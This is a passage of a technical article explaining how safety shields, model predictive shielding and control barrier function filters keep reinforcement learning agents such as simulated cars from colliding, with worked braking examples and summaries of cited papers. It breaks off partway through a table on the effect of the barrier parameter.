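# Safety shields, barrier functions and CBF-PID controllers as constraints on reinforcement learning agents

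## What it means to constrain a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have used the method to master the board game Go, and they now train agents to fly drones and drive cars. An agent's errors in driving a car can cause collisions, so engineers often place a safety filter between the agent and the throttle, brakes and steering. The filter checks each action and may change it before it takes effect.

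Three such mechanisms come up often. A safety shield blocks or replaces dangerous actions. A barrier-function filter uses a control barrier function (CBF), roughly a measure of the remaining safety margin, to correct an action as little as possible. A CBF-PID controller combines a CBF with a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry, which can for instance hold a car at a chosen speed. All three are meant to enforce the rule that a collision must not happen at any step, however much reward the risk would bring. Ordinary training does not enforce this rule.

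### A car and a stopped obstacle

A single car is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It drives along a straight road towards a stopped vehicle. Its *state* s consists of two numbers, the gap d to the obstacle and the speed v. Ten times a second the agent reads the state and picks an *action* a, here an acceleration. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*, written π and usually a neural network. After each action the *environment*, meaning the car and the road around it, returns a new state and a *reward* R(s, a): some points for progress, say, and a deduction for a collision. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards,

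V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. Many algorithms also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

At the start the agent does not know which actions pay. It has to find out by *exploration*, that is, by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and nothing in the procedure rules out full throttle towards a stopped vehicle. Suppose that this is what the agent now proposes:

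| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed v | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| Gap d to the obstacle | 40 m |
| Braking limit | 6 m/s² |
| Acceleration limit | 3 m/s² |
| Time step | 0.1 s |
| Required clearance | 2 m |
| Nominal action (the agent's proposal) | accelerate at 3 m/s² |

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate b stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/(2b). At 20 m/s, with braking at 6 m/s², the car stops in 3.3 seconds and covers 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m. If it brakes fully at once, it stops 6.7 m short of the obstacle, 4.7 m more than the required clearance. If it continues at 20 m/s instead, it uses up that 4.7 m in 0.23 seconds, a little over two decision intervals.

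### Why a penalty or a budget still permits a crash

Deducting points for crashes can teach the car to crash less often, but it does not rule crashes out. Suppose arriving scores 1 point, crashing scores −P, and staying parked scores 0. A policy that crashes on a fraction p of its trips averages (1 − p) − pP points, which beats staying parked whenever p < 1/(1 + P). With P = 100, a policy that crashes on one trip in two hundred still averages 0.495 points. Raising P lowers the crash rate below which driving beats staying parked, but no finite P lowers it to zero.

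Published driving rewards have been far more lenient than that. In 2021 Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out what nine reward functions from the research literature implied. Seven of them gave a drive that ends in a crash halfway a higher score than leaving the car parked. Even the strictest of the nine favoured driving over parking at a crash rate some 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

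Recent papers still follow this pattern. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes a reward of 1.0 for reaching the goal and a deduction of 0.75 for a collision, after which the episode continues, so an agent that crashes once and then arrives still nets 0.25. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), the deduction grows with speed, as C(1 + 0.1v), with C drawn at random between 0 and 1. At 20 m/s it is at most 3 points, equal to the reward for twelve waypoints at 0.25 each. This harms nobody in simulation, and the random coefficients serve to fill the road with diverse drivers, but such a penalty would be a poor basis for a safety guarantee on a real road.

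Knox and colleagues discuss the standard worry about making the collision penalty very large, which is that an agent that still drives badly will correctly learn not to drive at all. They suggest starting with a small weight on collisions and raising it as the policy improves. This may well help the agent learn, but it does not fix the more basic problem that even a well-chosen reward gives no guarantee about the trained policy. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that trained agents struggle in situations unlike those of their training. An agent that learns about collisions only from the penalty also has to collide before it can learn to avoid collisions.

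A more careful approach keeps safety out of the reward altogether. The usual formal model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a budget B:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ B.

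*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) casts emergency manoeuvres in this form, on the grounds that reward shaping alone lacks formal guarantees. An advantage is that the designer no longer has to decide how many minutes of travel time equal one crash. However, the budget applies to an average, so if B is 0.01 and discounting is negligible, a policy that crashes on one drive in a hundred satisfies the constraint. The average is also taken over starting situations, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes, so a policy can offset collisions in hard situations by avoiding them in easy ones.

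A hard constraint applies to each step separately. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) bounds the cost of every transition, while *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) requires that the probability of never entering a failure state be exactly 1. For the car, the constraint is d ≥ 2 m at every step. In theory, a hard constraint is the limiting case of a CMDP with a budget of zero, as Oh and colleagues note, but in practice an algorithm that estimates the cost from experience first needs some experience that incurs it. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish methods whose final policy is safe from methods that also keep every intermediate policy safe.

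Hard guarantees require a model, which according to Krasowski and colleagues must cover everything the real system can do that is relevant to safety. Softer methods need no model, so they are the only option where nobody has one this complete. Researchers also weaken the guarantee when an absolute one is impossible. For example, a drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically. For such cases, the review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes filters that keep the probability of harm below a threshold over a limited number of steps. In road traffic, researchers commonly use "legal safety", under which an unavoidable collision that another driver causes does not count as a violation.

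### Safe now and safe from now on

The *safe set* contains the states that satisfy the constraint now. For the car it is S = {(d, v) : d ≥ 2}. Being in S does not guarantee that the car can avoid a crash. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from the obstacle, is in S with 28 m to spare, but it needs 33.3 m to stop, so it will crash. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that satisfying a geometric constraint does not guarantee that any control can prevent a later violation.

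The useful set is therefore a smaller one, which counts the braking distance:

Ω = {(d, v) : d − v²/12 ≥ 2}.

Unlike S, Ω is forward invariant under full braking. A set is *forward invariant* under a policy if a system that starts in the set and follows the policy never leaves it (for Ω, x₀ ∈ Ω implies x_t ∈ Ω for all t ≥ 0). During a step of length τ under full braking, the gap and the braking distance v²/12 both shrink by vτ − 3τ², so d − v²/12 stays constant until the car stops. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), safety follows whenever a forward invariant set lies within the constraints. Ω is the largest such set for this car, because outside it even full braking stops the car too late.

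The *control bounds* are the limits on what the actuators can deliver, here a ∈ U = [−6, 3]. S would be enough if the car could stop instantly, but its braking is limited, so a filter needs *recursive feasibility*, the guarantee that it will find a permitted safe control now and at every future step. Formally, for every x ∈ Ω there must be an a ∈ U such that the next state f(x, a) is also in Ω.

Suppose a filter checks only that the gap will be at least 2 m after the next step. If the gap starts at 40 m, the filter allows a steady 20 m/s for nineteen steps, until the gap is exactly 2 m. No permitted action can then pass the check, because even full braking only shortens the next step's travel from 2 m to 1.97 m. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe a milder form of this failure in barrier-function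 filters that look only one step ahead. Those filters require braking before the last moment, but the braking requirement depends on the remaining margin and not on speed, even though stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

One way to obtain recursive feasibility is to keep a *backup policy* π_b, a fixed fallback manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues require that π_b keep the system in some terminal set once it is there, and that it bring the system to that set from the surrounding states within a fixed time without leaving the safe set. For the car, π_b is full braking, and the terminal set consists of the states in which the car is standing still at least 2 m from the obstacle. If the filter accepts an action only when the backup would still work afterwards, the next step always has at least one acceptable action, the backup itself.

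The weakness of this scheme is that it evaluates an action by what the *backup* would do next, even though the policy might have handled the situation well. For example, it doesn't account for a lane change the policy was about to make. Kim and colleagues identify this as a common source of unnecessary interventions.

### Masking, replacement and projection

A filter that can tell safe actions from unsafe ones also needs a rule for handling the unsafe ones. Suppose the car has come to within 36.66 m, still travelling at 20 m/s. One step of braking at 2 m/s² brings it to 34.67 m and 19.8 m/s. It then needs 32.67 m to stop, which leaves exactly the required 2 m. Gentler braking would leave less than that, so the safe actions are those from −6 to −2 m/s², and the agent's proposal, still +3 m/s², is unsafe.

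*Masking* removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. With a finite list of actions, the filter sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. The agent then uses its own policy to pick an action between −6 and −2. The filter needs the whole range of safe actions in advance, and for continuous actions that range may have an awkward shape. Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the full range of actions onto the safe range, but their formula requires the two ranges to have the same centre, and here the centres are −1.5 and −4.

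*Replacement* substitutes a safe action when the agent chooses an unsafe one. The substitute may be a random draw from the safe actions or the output of a failsafe controller, which in this case would brake at −6. Replacement needs only one verified action, and Krasowski and colleagues consider the failsafe version the only feasible option when time is too short to compute the safe range. The change in action can be abrupt, as in the jump from +3 to −6.

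*Projection* moves the proposal to the nearest safe action:

minimise |a′ − a| over all a′ that pass the safety test.

For the car, the answer is −2. The filter has to solve this small optimisation problem at every step, which requires a meaningful distance between actions. Accelerations have one, but there is no obvious distance between "change lane" and "stay".

In all of these cases, the test may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

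### Where the named mechanisms belong

Krasowski and colleagues classify the classic safety shield as a replacement method and control barrier functions as a projection method. This describes the typical case, but other papers draw the lines differently. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also counts masking as shielding, under the name "pre-shielding". Oh and colleagues distinguish shields, which are derived from a simplified model with finitely many states, from safety filters, which work directly on the original, often continuous, system. The categories can also come close to overlapping. At one setting of its main parameter, Xu and colleagues' barrier-function filter applies the same test as *model predictive shielding*, which checks whether the backup would still be safe after the proposed action. The only difference is that when the test fails, the shield switches to the backup,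 while the filter moves to the closest control that passes.

The CBF-PID controller differs from the other two in that its name describes a stack of parts. It comes mainly from research on connected and automated vehicles, which share data by radio. *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) groups the three names in its discussion of related work. It mentions work that defines "a safety shield or barrier" to assist the learning algorithm, and separately work that gives each vehicle a safety-checking module with a CBF-PID controller. Its experiments include a baseline from the second group, in which a learned policy chooses the manoeuvre and a PID controller carries it out under the supervision of a barrier function. The paper calls this baseline "MARL-PID with CBF Safety Shield", where MARL stands for multi-agent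 reinforcement learning, so one label combines all three names.

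## Building a safety shield

Designers usually build a safety shield by working out in advance which actions could lead to a violation, based on a written rule and a simplified model of the world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure for learning agents. A designer writes the rule in temporal logic and reduces the environment to a finite model. A program then solves a game between the agent and the environment, which yields a list of safe actions for every state in the model. While the agent runs, the shield only has to look up the list for the current state.

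### The rule and the model

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators about time. G means "at every step from now on", and X means "at the next step". For a car that must stay at least one cell away from an obstacle, the rule is

G(gap ≥ 1).

A rule can also link several steps. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, its inflow valve also has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Half of this requirement reads

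G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. The method covers only *safety* rules, where every violation becomes certain after a finite number of steps. This includes "never touch the obstacle" but not "eventually reach the destination", because a car that has not arrived yet may still do so.

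The model of the tank contains only what the designer knows for certain. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the tank holds 100 litres. The designer doesn't need to know the exact flow at a given moment, or how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent is supposed to learn. The model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an *abstraction*, must include everything the real tank can do. It may also include things the real tank never does, but these make the shield stricter than necessary, not unsafe.

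The main downside of the method, according to Alshiekh and colleagues, is that someone has to supply this model. The guarantee also holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows, because in their construction the agent automatically wins the game if the environment does something the model excludes.

### Solving the safety game

The program combines the rule and the model into a *safety game*. In each round, the environment makes any move the model permits and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The states from which the agent can guarantee that it never loses form the *winning region*, which corresponds to the set Ω for the car with continuous gap and speed.

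Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, describe the standard way to find this region. The program starts with all states that satisfy the rule now and repeatedly discards those from which the agent cannot be sure of staying in the set:

W₀ = {s : s satisfies the rule},

W_{i+1} = {s ∈ W_i : for some action a, every state that can follow s under a is in W_i}.

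A finite model has finitely many states to discard, so eventually a round discards none. The remaining set is a *fixpoint*, and it is the winning region.

For example, a car on a grid drives towards a stationary obstacle at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. In each step, the agent first changes the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves that number of cells. W₀ contains every state with a gap of at least 1, whatever the speed. In the first round, a car at speed 3 can at best slow to 2 and move two cells, so it needs a gap of 3 to finish the step with a gap of 1. By the same reasoning, a car at speed 2 needs a gap of 2. In the second round, a car at speed 3 needs a gap of 4, because it finishes its step at speed 2, where it now needs a gap of 2.

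| Speed | Smallest gap in W₀ | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A third round changes nothing, so the smallest safe gaps are 1, 1, 2 and 4 cells. If the grid covers gaps up to 10 cells, 40 states satisfy the rule, and the game discards four of them: a gap of 1 at speed 2, and gaps of 1, 2 and 3 at speed 3. In these states the car has not crashed yet, but nothing can prevent the crash.

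Suppose the car is at speed 2 with a gap of 4. Accelerating would bring it to speed 3 with a gap of 1, but at that speed it would need a gap of 4, so the shield blocks this action. Keeping the speed leads to a gap of 2 at speed 2, which is just enough. Braking leads to a gap of 3 at speed 1. The shield allows both keeping the speed and braking.

In this example, each action has only one possible outcome. Suppose instead that the road may be icy, so a moving car may slide one cell further than intended. An action is now safe only if it is safe both with and without the slide, and the smallest safe gaps rise to 1, 1, 3 and 6. At speed 2 and gap 4, the shield allows only braking, even on a day without ice.

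The game for the water tank has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds and can add 6 litres in that time, so the ban has to start before the tank is full. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation, so it interferes as little as the model permits.

### Before or after the agent's choice

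Alshiekh and colleagues use either a *preemptive* shield, which masks unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or a *post-posed* shield, which replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. A post-posed shield works even with a policy that was trained without a shield.

The basic version of replacement substitutes an arbitrary safe action. On the grid, an agent that wants to accelerate at speed 2 and gap 4 could be made to keep its speed or brake, depending on how the designer numbered the actions. To avoid this, the agent can rank the actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. Corsi and colleagues instead pick the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, which makes their shield a form of projection. They add that this choice does not guarantee good long-term results and that selecting the best substitute is still an open problem.

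### The experiments of 2017

In one of the first tests, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9×9 grid without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. In another, it shared a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent. Computing the shield on a desktop computer took 2 seconds for the first test and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards.

A simulated car had to drive clockwise around a block in a 480×480-pixel image, moving 3 pixels per step and choosing among eight headings. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

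Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a shield on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield prevented all violations and left the agent's score about the same. In the water tank task, agents with and without a shield both found the best policy, but the shielded agents found it sooner.

A correct shield on a correct model has to produce zero violations, so these results mostly confirm that the models were correct. Correct models were easier to build here than they would be for driving on a road. The grid-world models were exact, and in Seaquest the shield read the oxygen level from the simulator's internal state, while the agent saw only screen images. The experiments also show that a shield for a problem of this size takes seconds to compute and need not stop the agent from learning.

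Researchers have since extended the theory in many directions, but *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few reinforcement learning projects have applied it. The paper provides a toolchain that connects shields to Gymnasium, a standard programming interface for training environments.

### Finer grids and more vehicles

A real car's gap and speed vary continuously, so the designer has to divide them into cells, and the shield has to treat every state in a cell as if it were the worst one. For example, the earlier car with a braking limit of 6 m/s² needs 35.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, including the 2 m clearance, so it can still stop when it is 39 m from the obstacle. But if its cell covers gaps of 35 to 40 m and speeds of 20 to 25 m/s, the worst state is a 35 m gap at 25 m/s, where the car would need 54 m. The game therefore discards the whole cell, and the shield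 makes the car brake far earlier than necessary.

Smaller cells reduce this waste but require more computing time. Corsi and colleagues simulated a robot with a two-dimensional position and a heading, and shrank the cells from 0.10 to 0.06 units in each position dimension and from 0.30 to 0.20 radians in heading. This roughly quadrupled the number of cells and increased the time needed to prepare the model and the shields from 3 minutes to 19. Even with a fine grid, the method can fail to find a safe controller when one exists.

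Storing a shield as a list of all cells also takes a lot of memory. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) converts the finished shield into a decision tree, which needs far less. It uses simulations to approximate where the system can go from each cell, because the exact calculation is often too hard. This makes the method practical for complicated systems, but a finite number of simulations can miss a rare outcome, so the result is weaker than a proof.

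Other vehicles increase the number of states the most, because the model has to include every combination of their positions and speeds. On the small grid, one moving vehicle ahead has 10 possible gaps and 4 possible speeds, which combine with the car's own 4 speeds to make 160 states. With five such vehicles there are 4 × 40⁵ states, or about 410 million. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the problem into submodels to reduce this burden, computes their shields in parallel, and connects them by passing information from one to the next.

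The designer also has to decide what to assume about the other vehicles. If the vehicle ahead could stop instantly at any moment, a car at speed 3 needs the full gap of 4 cells. If the vehicle ahead can lose at most one unit of speed per step, like the car itself, a follower at the same speed needs only 1 cell, because it can brake just as hard at the same time. At that distance, the shield allows only braking. The shorter gap is safe only as long as the assumption is true, and a vehicle that hits something stops much faster than its brakes allow.

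### Accepting a small risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however improbable. If a pedestrian might step into the road at any time, the shield can leave the agent with almost no permitted actions. A *probabilistic shield* uses estimates of how likely each outcome is and blocks only the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk r(a) of an action as the probability of a violation within the next k steps, assuming that the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards. Their shield allows an action a if

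δ · r(a) ≤ r(a*),

where a* is the safest available action and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the smallest possible risk. If three actions carry risks of 1%, 1.5% and 5%, the shield allows the first two.

This relative threshold always leaves at least one action, but it allows an action with a 60% risk when the safest one carries 30%, and it blocks every action with any risk when the safest one carries none. An absolute threshold, such as 2%, avoids both problems but may rule out every action, in which case Könighofer and colleagues use the safest one.

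Neither threshold limits the risk of the whole journey. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example in which the agent twice chooses between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster, then faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the end. If the overall limit is 20%, the agent may take one risky action, for a total risk of 19%, but not both, since 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, because each risky action on its own raises the remaining risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double. To enforce the limit, the shield would have to track the risks already taken.

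Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which even a shield that keeps a perfect record cannot hold every policy within the limit and also leave every safe policy alone. Their proof amounts to a coin toss with a 50% limit on the chance of disaster. Whichever side comes up, the agent can then choose disaster or safety. A policy that chooses disaster after only one of the two sides meets the limit, but a policy that chooses it after both always ends in disaster. The shield observes only the side that came up, not what the policy would have done after the other. If it lets the agent choose disaster after heads, it has to forbid that choice after tails, so it blocks a policy that chooses disaster only after tails and would have met the limit.

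Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that always respect the limit and allow as much as they can within it. One version starts out like a classical shield and records the choices it blocks. After each episode it adds those that provably keep the total risk low enough. They tested it on a simulated drone delivery with a crash limit of 20%:

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of the agent's actions allowed |
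|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 21% |
| Threshold for each action | 24% | 100% |
| Built up from experience | 16% | 54% |

The threshold shield had no effect on this agent. The new shield was safe enough and much less restrictive than the classical one, but it used about 430 MB of additional memory for a model with only 1,859 states, while the classical shield used less than 2 MB. All of these shields need the correct probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement to ranges of probabilities.

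### Computing only the states just ahead

An agent visits only a tiny part of a large model, so most of an exhaustive calculation is wasted. Könighofer and colleagues avoid this with *online shielding*, which does the calculation while the agent is moving. For example, a service robot in a corridor has no decision to make until the next crossing. As it drives, the shield generates every situation the robot might meet there, including all possible movements of the other robots. It then calculates the risk of each direction over some number of steps beyond the crossing. The results should be ready when the robot arrives. The designer needs to know how likely each of the other robots is to go each way, and Könighofer and colleagues suggest learning these probabilities from observation.

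Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The method is poorly suited to controlling a car's throttle and brakes. Its computing time is not guaranteed, so the agent must be able to wait if the answer is late. The number of situations also grows with the number of agents and decision points, and they doubt that the method would work where every step requires a decision, which is the case for a car that decides ten times a second.

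A shield with a short horizon can also miss danger. The car 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s can no longer stop in time, but a shield that looks ten steps, or one second, ahead finds no risk because under full braking the violation is still two seconds away. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points, but the horizon a car needs depends on its speed.

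### Model predictive shielding

Checking a backup policy deals with this problem without a table of all states. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposed the following procedure for each step:

1. Simulate the action that the agent proposes, to find the next state.
2. From that state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
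3. If the simulated run comes to rest safely without breaking the rule on the way, apply the agent's action. Otherwise apply the backup's action.

A state is *recoverable* if the backup succeeds from it. Since the backup is always available from a recoverable state, a car that starts in one always stays within the recoverable states.

The method needs up to N steps of simulation per decision, but no fixpoint or grid. New obstacles can be added directly to the simulation. If the computer runs out of time, the shield can treat the next state as unrecoverable and use the backup, which is still safe. However, Bastani assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic and that the sensors locate every obstacle accurately. N must also be large enough for the backup to finish. With N = 20, the check covers nineteen steps of braking, so it fails at any speed above 11.4 m/s, even on an empty road.

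Full braking is a sufficient backup for the car, but other robots need more elaborate backups. A walking robot may fall over if it stops abruptly, so Bastani suggests training a recovery policy with reinforcement learning to bring it to a standstill, and using a conventional feedback controller to keep it upright.

The table shows this shield applied to the car, which starts 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, while the agent keeps proposing to accelerate at 3 m/s². The last columns give the clearance that would remain if the car braked fully after the proposed action, and the acceleration that the shield applies.

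| Step | Gap after the proposed action | Speed after it | Final clearance | Applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.99 m | 20.3 m/s | 3.64 m | +3 m/s² |
| 2 | 35.94 m | 20.6 m/s | 0.58 m | −6 m/s² |
| 3 | 34.00 m | 20.0 m/s | 0.67 m | −6 m/s² |

The shield permits one step of acceleration, because the car could still stop 3.64 m from the obstacle. A second step would reduce this to 0.58 m, less than the required 2 m, so the shield applies full braking for 1.6 seconds. At 10.7 m/s it permits one more step of acceleration, then brakes the car to a halt 2.02 m from the obstacle.

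### The jump from throttle to brake

The car stays safe throughout, but its acceleration changes from +3 to −6 m/s² within a tenth of a second, which would be uncomfortable for passengers. Braking at only 1.2 m/s² in the second step would have passed the same test. The shield brakes five times as hard because it can apply only the agent's action or the backup's. Könighofer and colleagues make the general comparison that a classical shield lets the agent choose any safe action, whereas model predictive shielding imposes a particular one.

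A better choice of substitute action would soften the jump, but some abruptness would remain, because a shield that interferes only when it must will often have to make a large correction. In the first step the car had 4.7 m to spare, and the shield let the agent use up 3.0 m of it by accelerating towards an obstacle.

Later versions of the method improve the backup. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed manoeuvre with a planner that looks for the safe recovery with the highest reward. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that all of these variants still need a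 description of the safe states for planning.

The designer can also make smoothness part of the rule. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, compute shields that limit speed, acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. On the small grid, the rule could forbid the car to brake in the step right after it speeds up. A car that has just sped up to 1, 2 or 3 cells per step then needs a gap of 2, 4 or 7 cells, instead of 1, 2 or 4. The shield therefore intervenes earlier, but it never has to switch directly from acceleration to braking.

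Such a rule requires memory, since the current speed is not enough to determine whether the car has just accelerated. In a model whose states are positions, speed depends on two successive states, acceleration on three and jerk on four. Cano and colleagues prove that a limit on the k-th derivative can require a shield to remember k states, so each further derivative multiplies the number of cases. To reduce the work, their program first discards all movements that are too fast, then considers acceleration, and then jerk.

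On a 540×120-cell grid, this took 24 seconds on a laptop, while a program that handled all limits at once did not finish within a minute. With a higher top speed and somewhat looser limits on the same grid, neither finished. In simulation, shields that limited more derivatives led to slower driving and fewer sharp turns.

### Rules that change along the way

A shield computed in advance applies to one fixed rule, but a robot in unfamiliar surroundings discovers new obstacles as it moves, and each one changes the rule. Corsi and colleagues consider a robot that sees a square area around itself. On their coarsest grid, this area has 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible rules, too many to compute a shield for each. They instead compute one shield for each cell and combine the relevant ones when obstacles appear.

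To combine two shields, the program first keeps only the actions that both allow. This may leave some states without any action, for example when the robot can avoid one obstacle only by turning left and another only by turning right. The program therefore runs the fixpoint computation again on what is left, which is quicker than starting from the full model because many actions have already been removed.

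The shield treats everything outside the visible area as unsafe, so the robot must always be able to remain within the area it can see. If a newly visible obstacle leaves no safe action under the new shield, the old one stays in force until a later shield covers the robot's position. This works as long as the obstacles do not move, because the old shield guaranteed safety within its own area.

In 70 random navigation tasks for each grid size, this method was up to five times as fast as computing a new shield at every step. It still took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, while the simulated robot moved in steps of 0.1 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a robot that can pause, but not for a car moving at 20 m/s. Some of the simulated robots also got stuck, though they stayed safe.

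Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) handle a different kind of change in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. When an assumption about the environment turns out to be false, a program rewrites the rule while the agent is running. Their method also needs a finite model, and they warn that the repair can become a bottleneck when rules are large or changes are frequent. For a fast vehicle among newly discovered obstacles, model predictive shielding is more practical despite its unnecessary interventions, because it simulates only one manoeuvre at each step.

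## Building a barrier-function filter

Model predictive shielding let the car accelerate until the last moment and then applied full braking. A barrier-function filter avoids much of this abrupt change by limiting how fast the car may use up its safety margin. The designer chooses a function h that measures the margin and derives a condition on the control from it. At every step, a small optimisation program finds the control closest to the agent's proposal among those that meet the condition. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the method in its present form from 2014 onwards, with adaptive cruise control as an early application. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019) state the theory compactly in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*.

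### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

The function h has to be non-negative exactly on the set in which the system should stay. For the car, this is the set Ω of states from which it can still stop in time, so a suitable choice is

h(d, v) = d − 2 − v²/12.

The barrier function h is the gap that would remain after full braking, minus the required 2 m. At a gap of 40 m and a speed of 20 m/s, h is 4.67 m.

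A filter could keep h from becoming negative by forbidding it to decrease at all. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is too restrictive. The car would have to brake fully even if the obstacle were a kilometre away. The CBF condition instead allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

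ḣ ≥ −γh.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive constant unrelated to the discount factor of the same name. When h reaches zero, the right-hand side is also zero, so h cannot fall further. A system that always meets the condition satisfies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). With γ = 1 per second, the margin of 4.67 m may shrink to 1.72 m after one second and 0.63 m after two, but it never reaches zero. The general theory replaces γh with α(h), where α can be any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0.

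To apply the condition to the car, the designer works out how h changes. The gap shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate a, so

ḣ = −v − va/6.

At 40 m and 20 m/s, the condition becomes −20 − 3.33a ≥ −4.67, which means a ≤ −4.6. The car has to brake at 4.6 m/s² or more. For any gap and speed, the condition reads

a ≤ −6 + 6γh/v.

The last term is never negative inside Ω, so full braking at 6 m/s² always meets the condition and the filter never requires more braking than the brakes can deliver.

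### The quadratic program

The same derivation works for any system whose dynamics are *control-affine*, meaning that the control u enters linearly:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

By the chain rule, ḣ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, where ∇h is the vector of partial derivatives of h. For the car, f = (−v, 0), g = (0, 1) and ∇h = (1, −v/6), which gives the formula above. Since ḣ is linear in u, the condition is a linear inequality, and the filter solves

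minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −γh(x) and u ∈ U,

where u_nom is the nominal action. This is the CBF-QP. It is a quadratic program, that is, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which standard solvers handle in milliseconds. With a single control it amounts to a cap: the agent proposes +3 m/s², and the filter applies −4.6.

With several controls, the meaning of "closest" depends on how the designer weights them. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, penalise a change in acceleration 30 times as heavily as a change in steering rate, so their filter tends to avoid danger by steering.

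The functions f and g come from the designer's model, so an error in the model is also an error in the constraint. Taylor and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on an accurate model.

### What γ changes

The larger γ is, the later and harder the filter intervenes. The table shows this for a car at 20 m/s whose agent proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s².

| γ (per second) | Gap at which the filter starts to limit the agent | Highest acceleration allowed at 40 m |
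|---|---|---|
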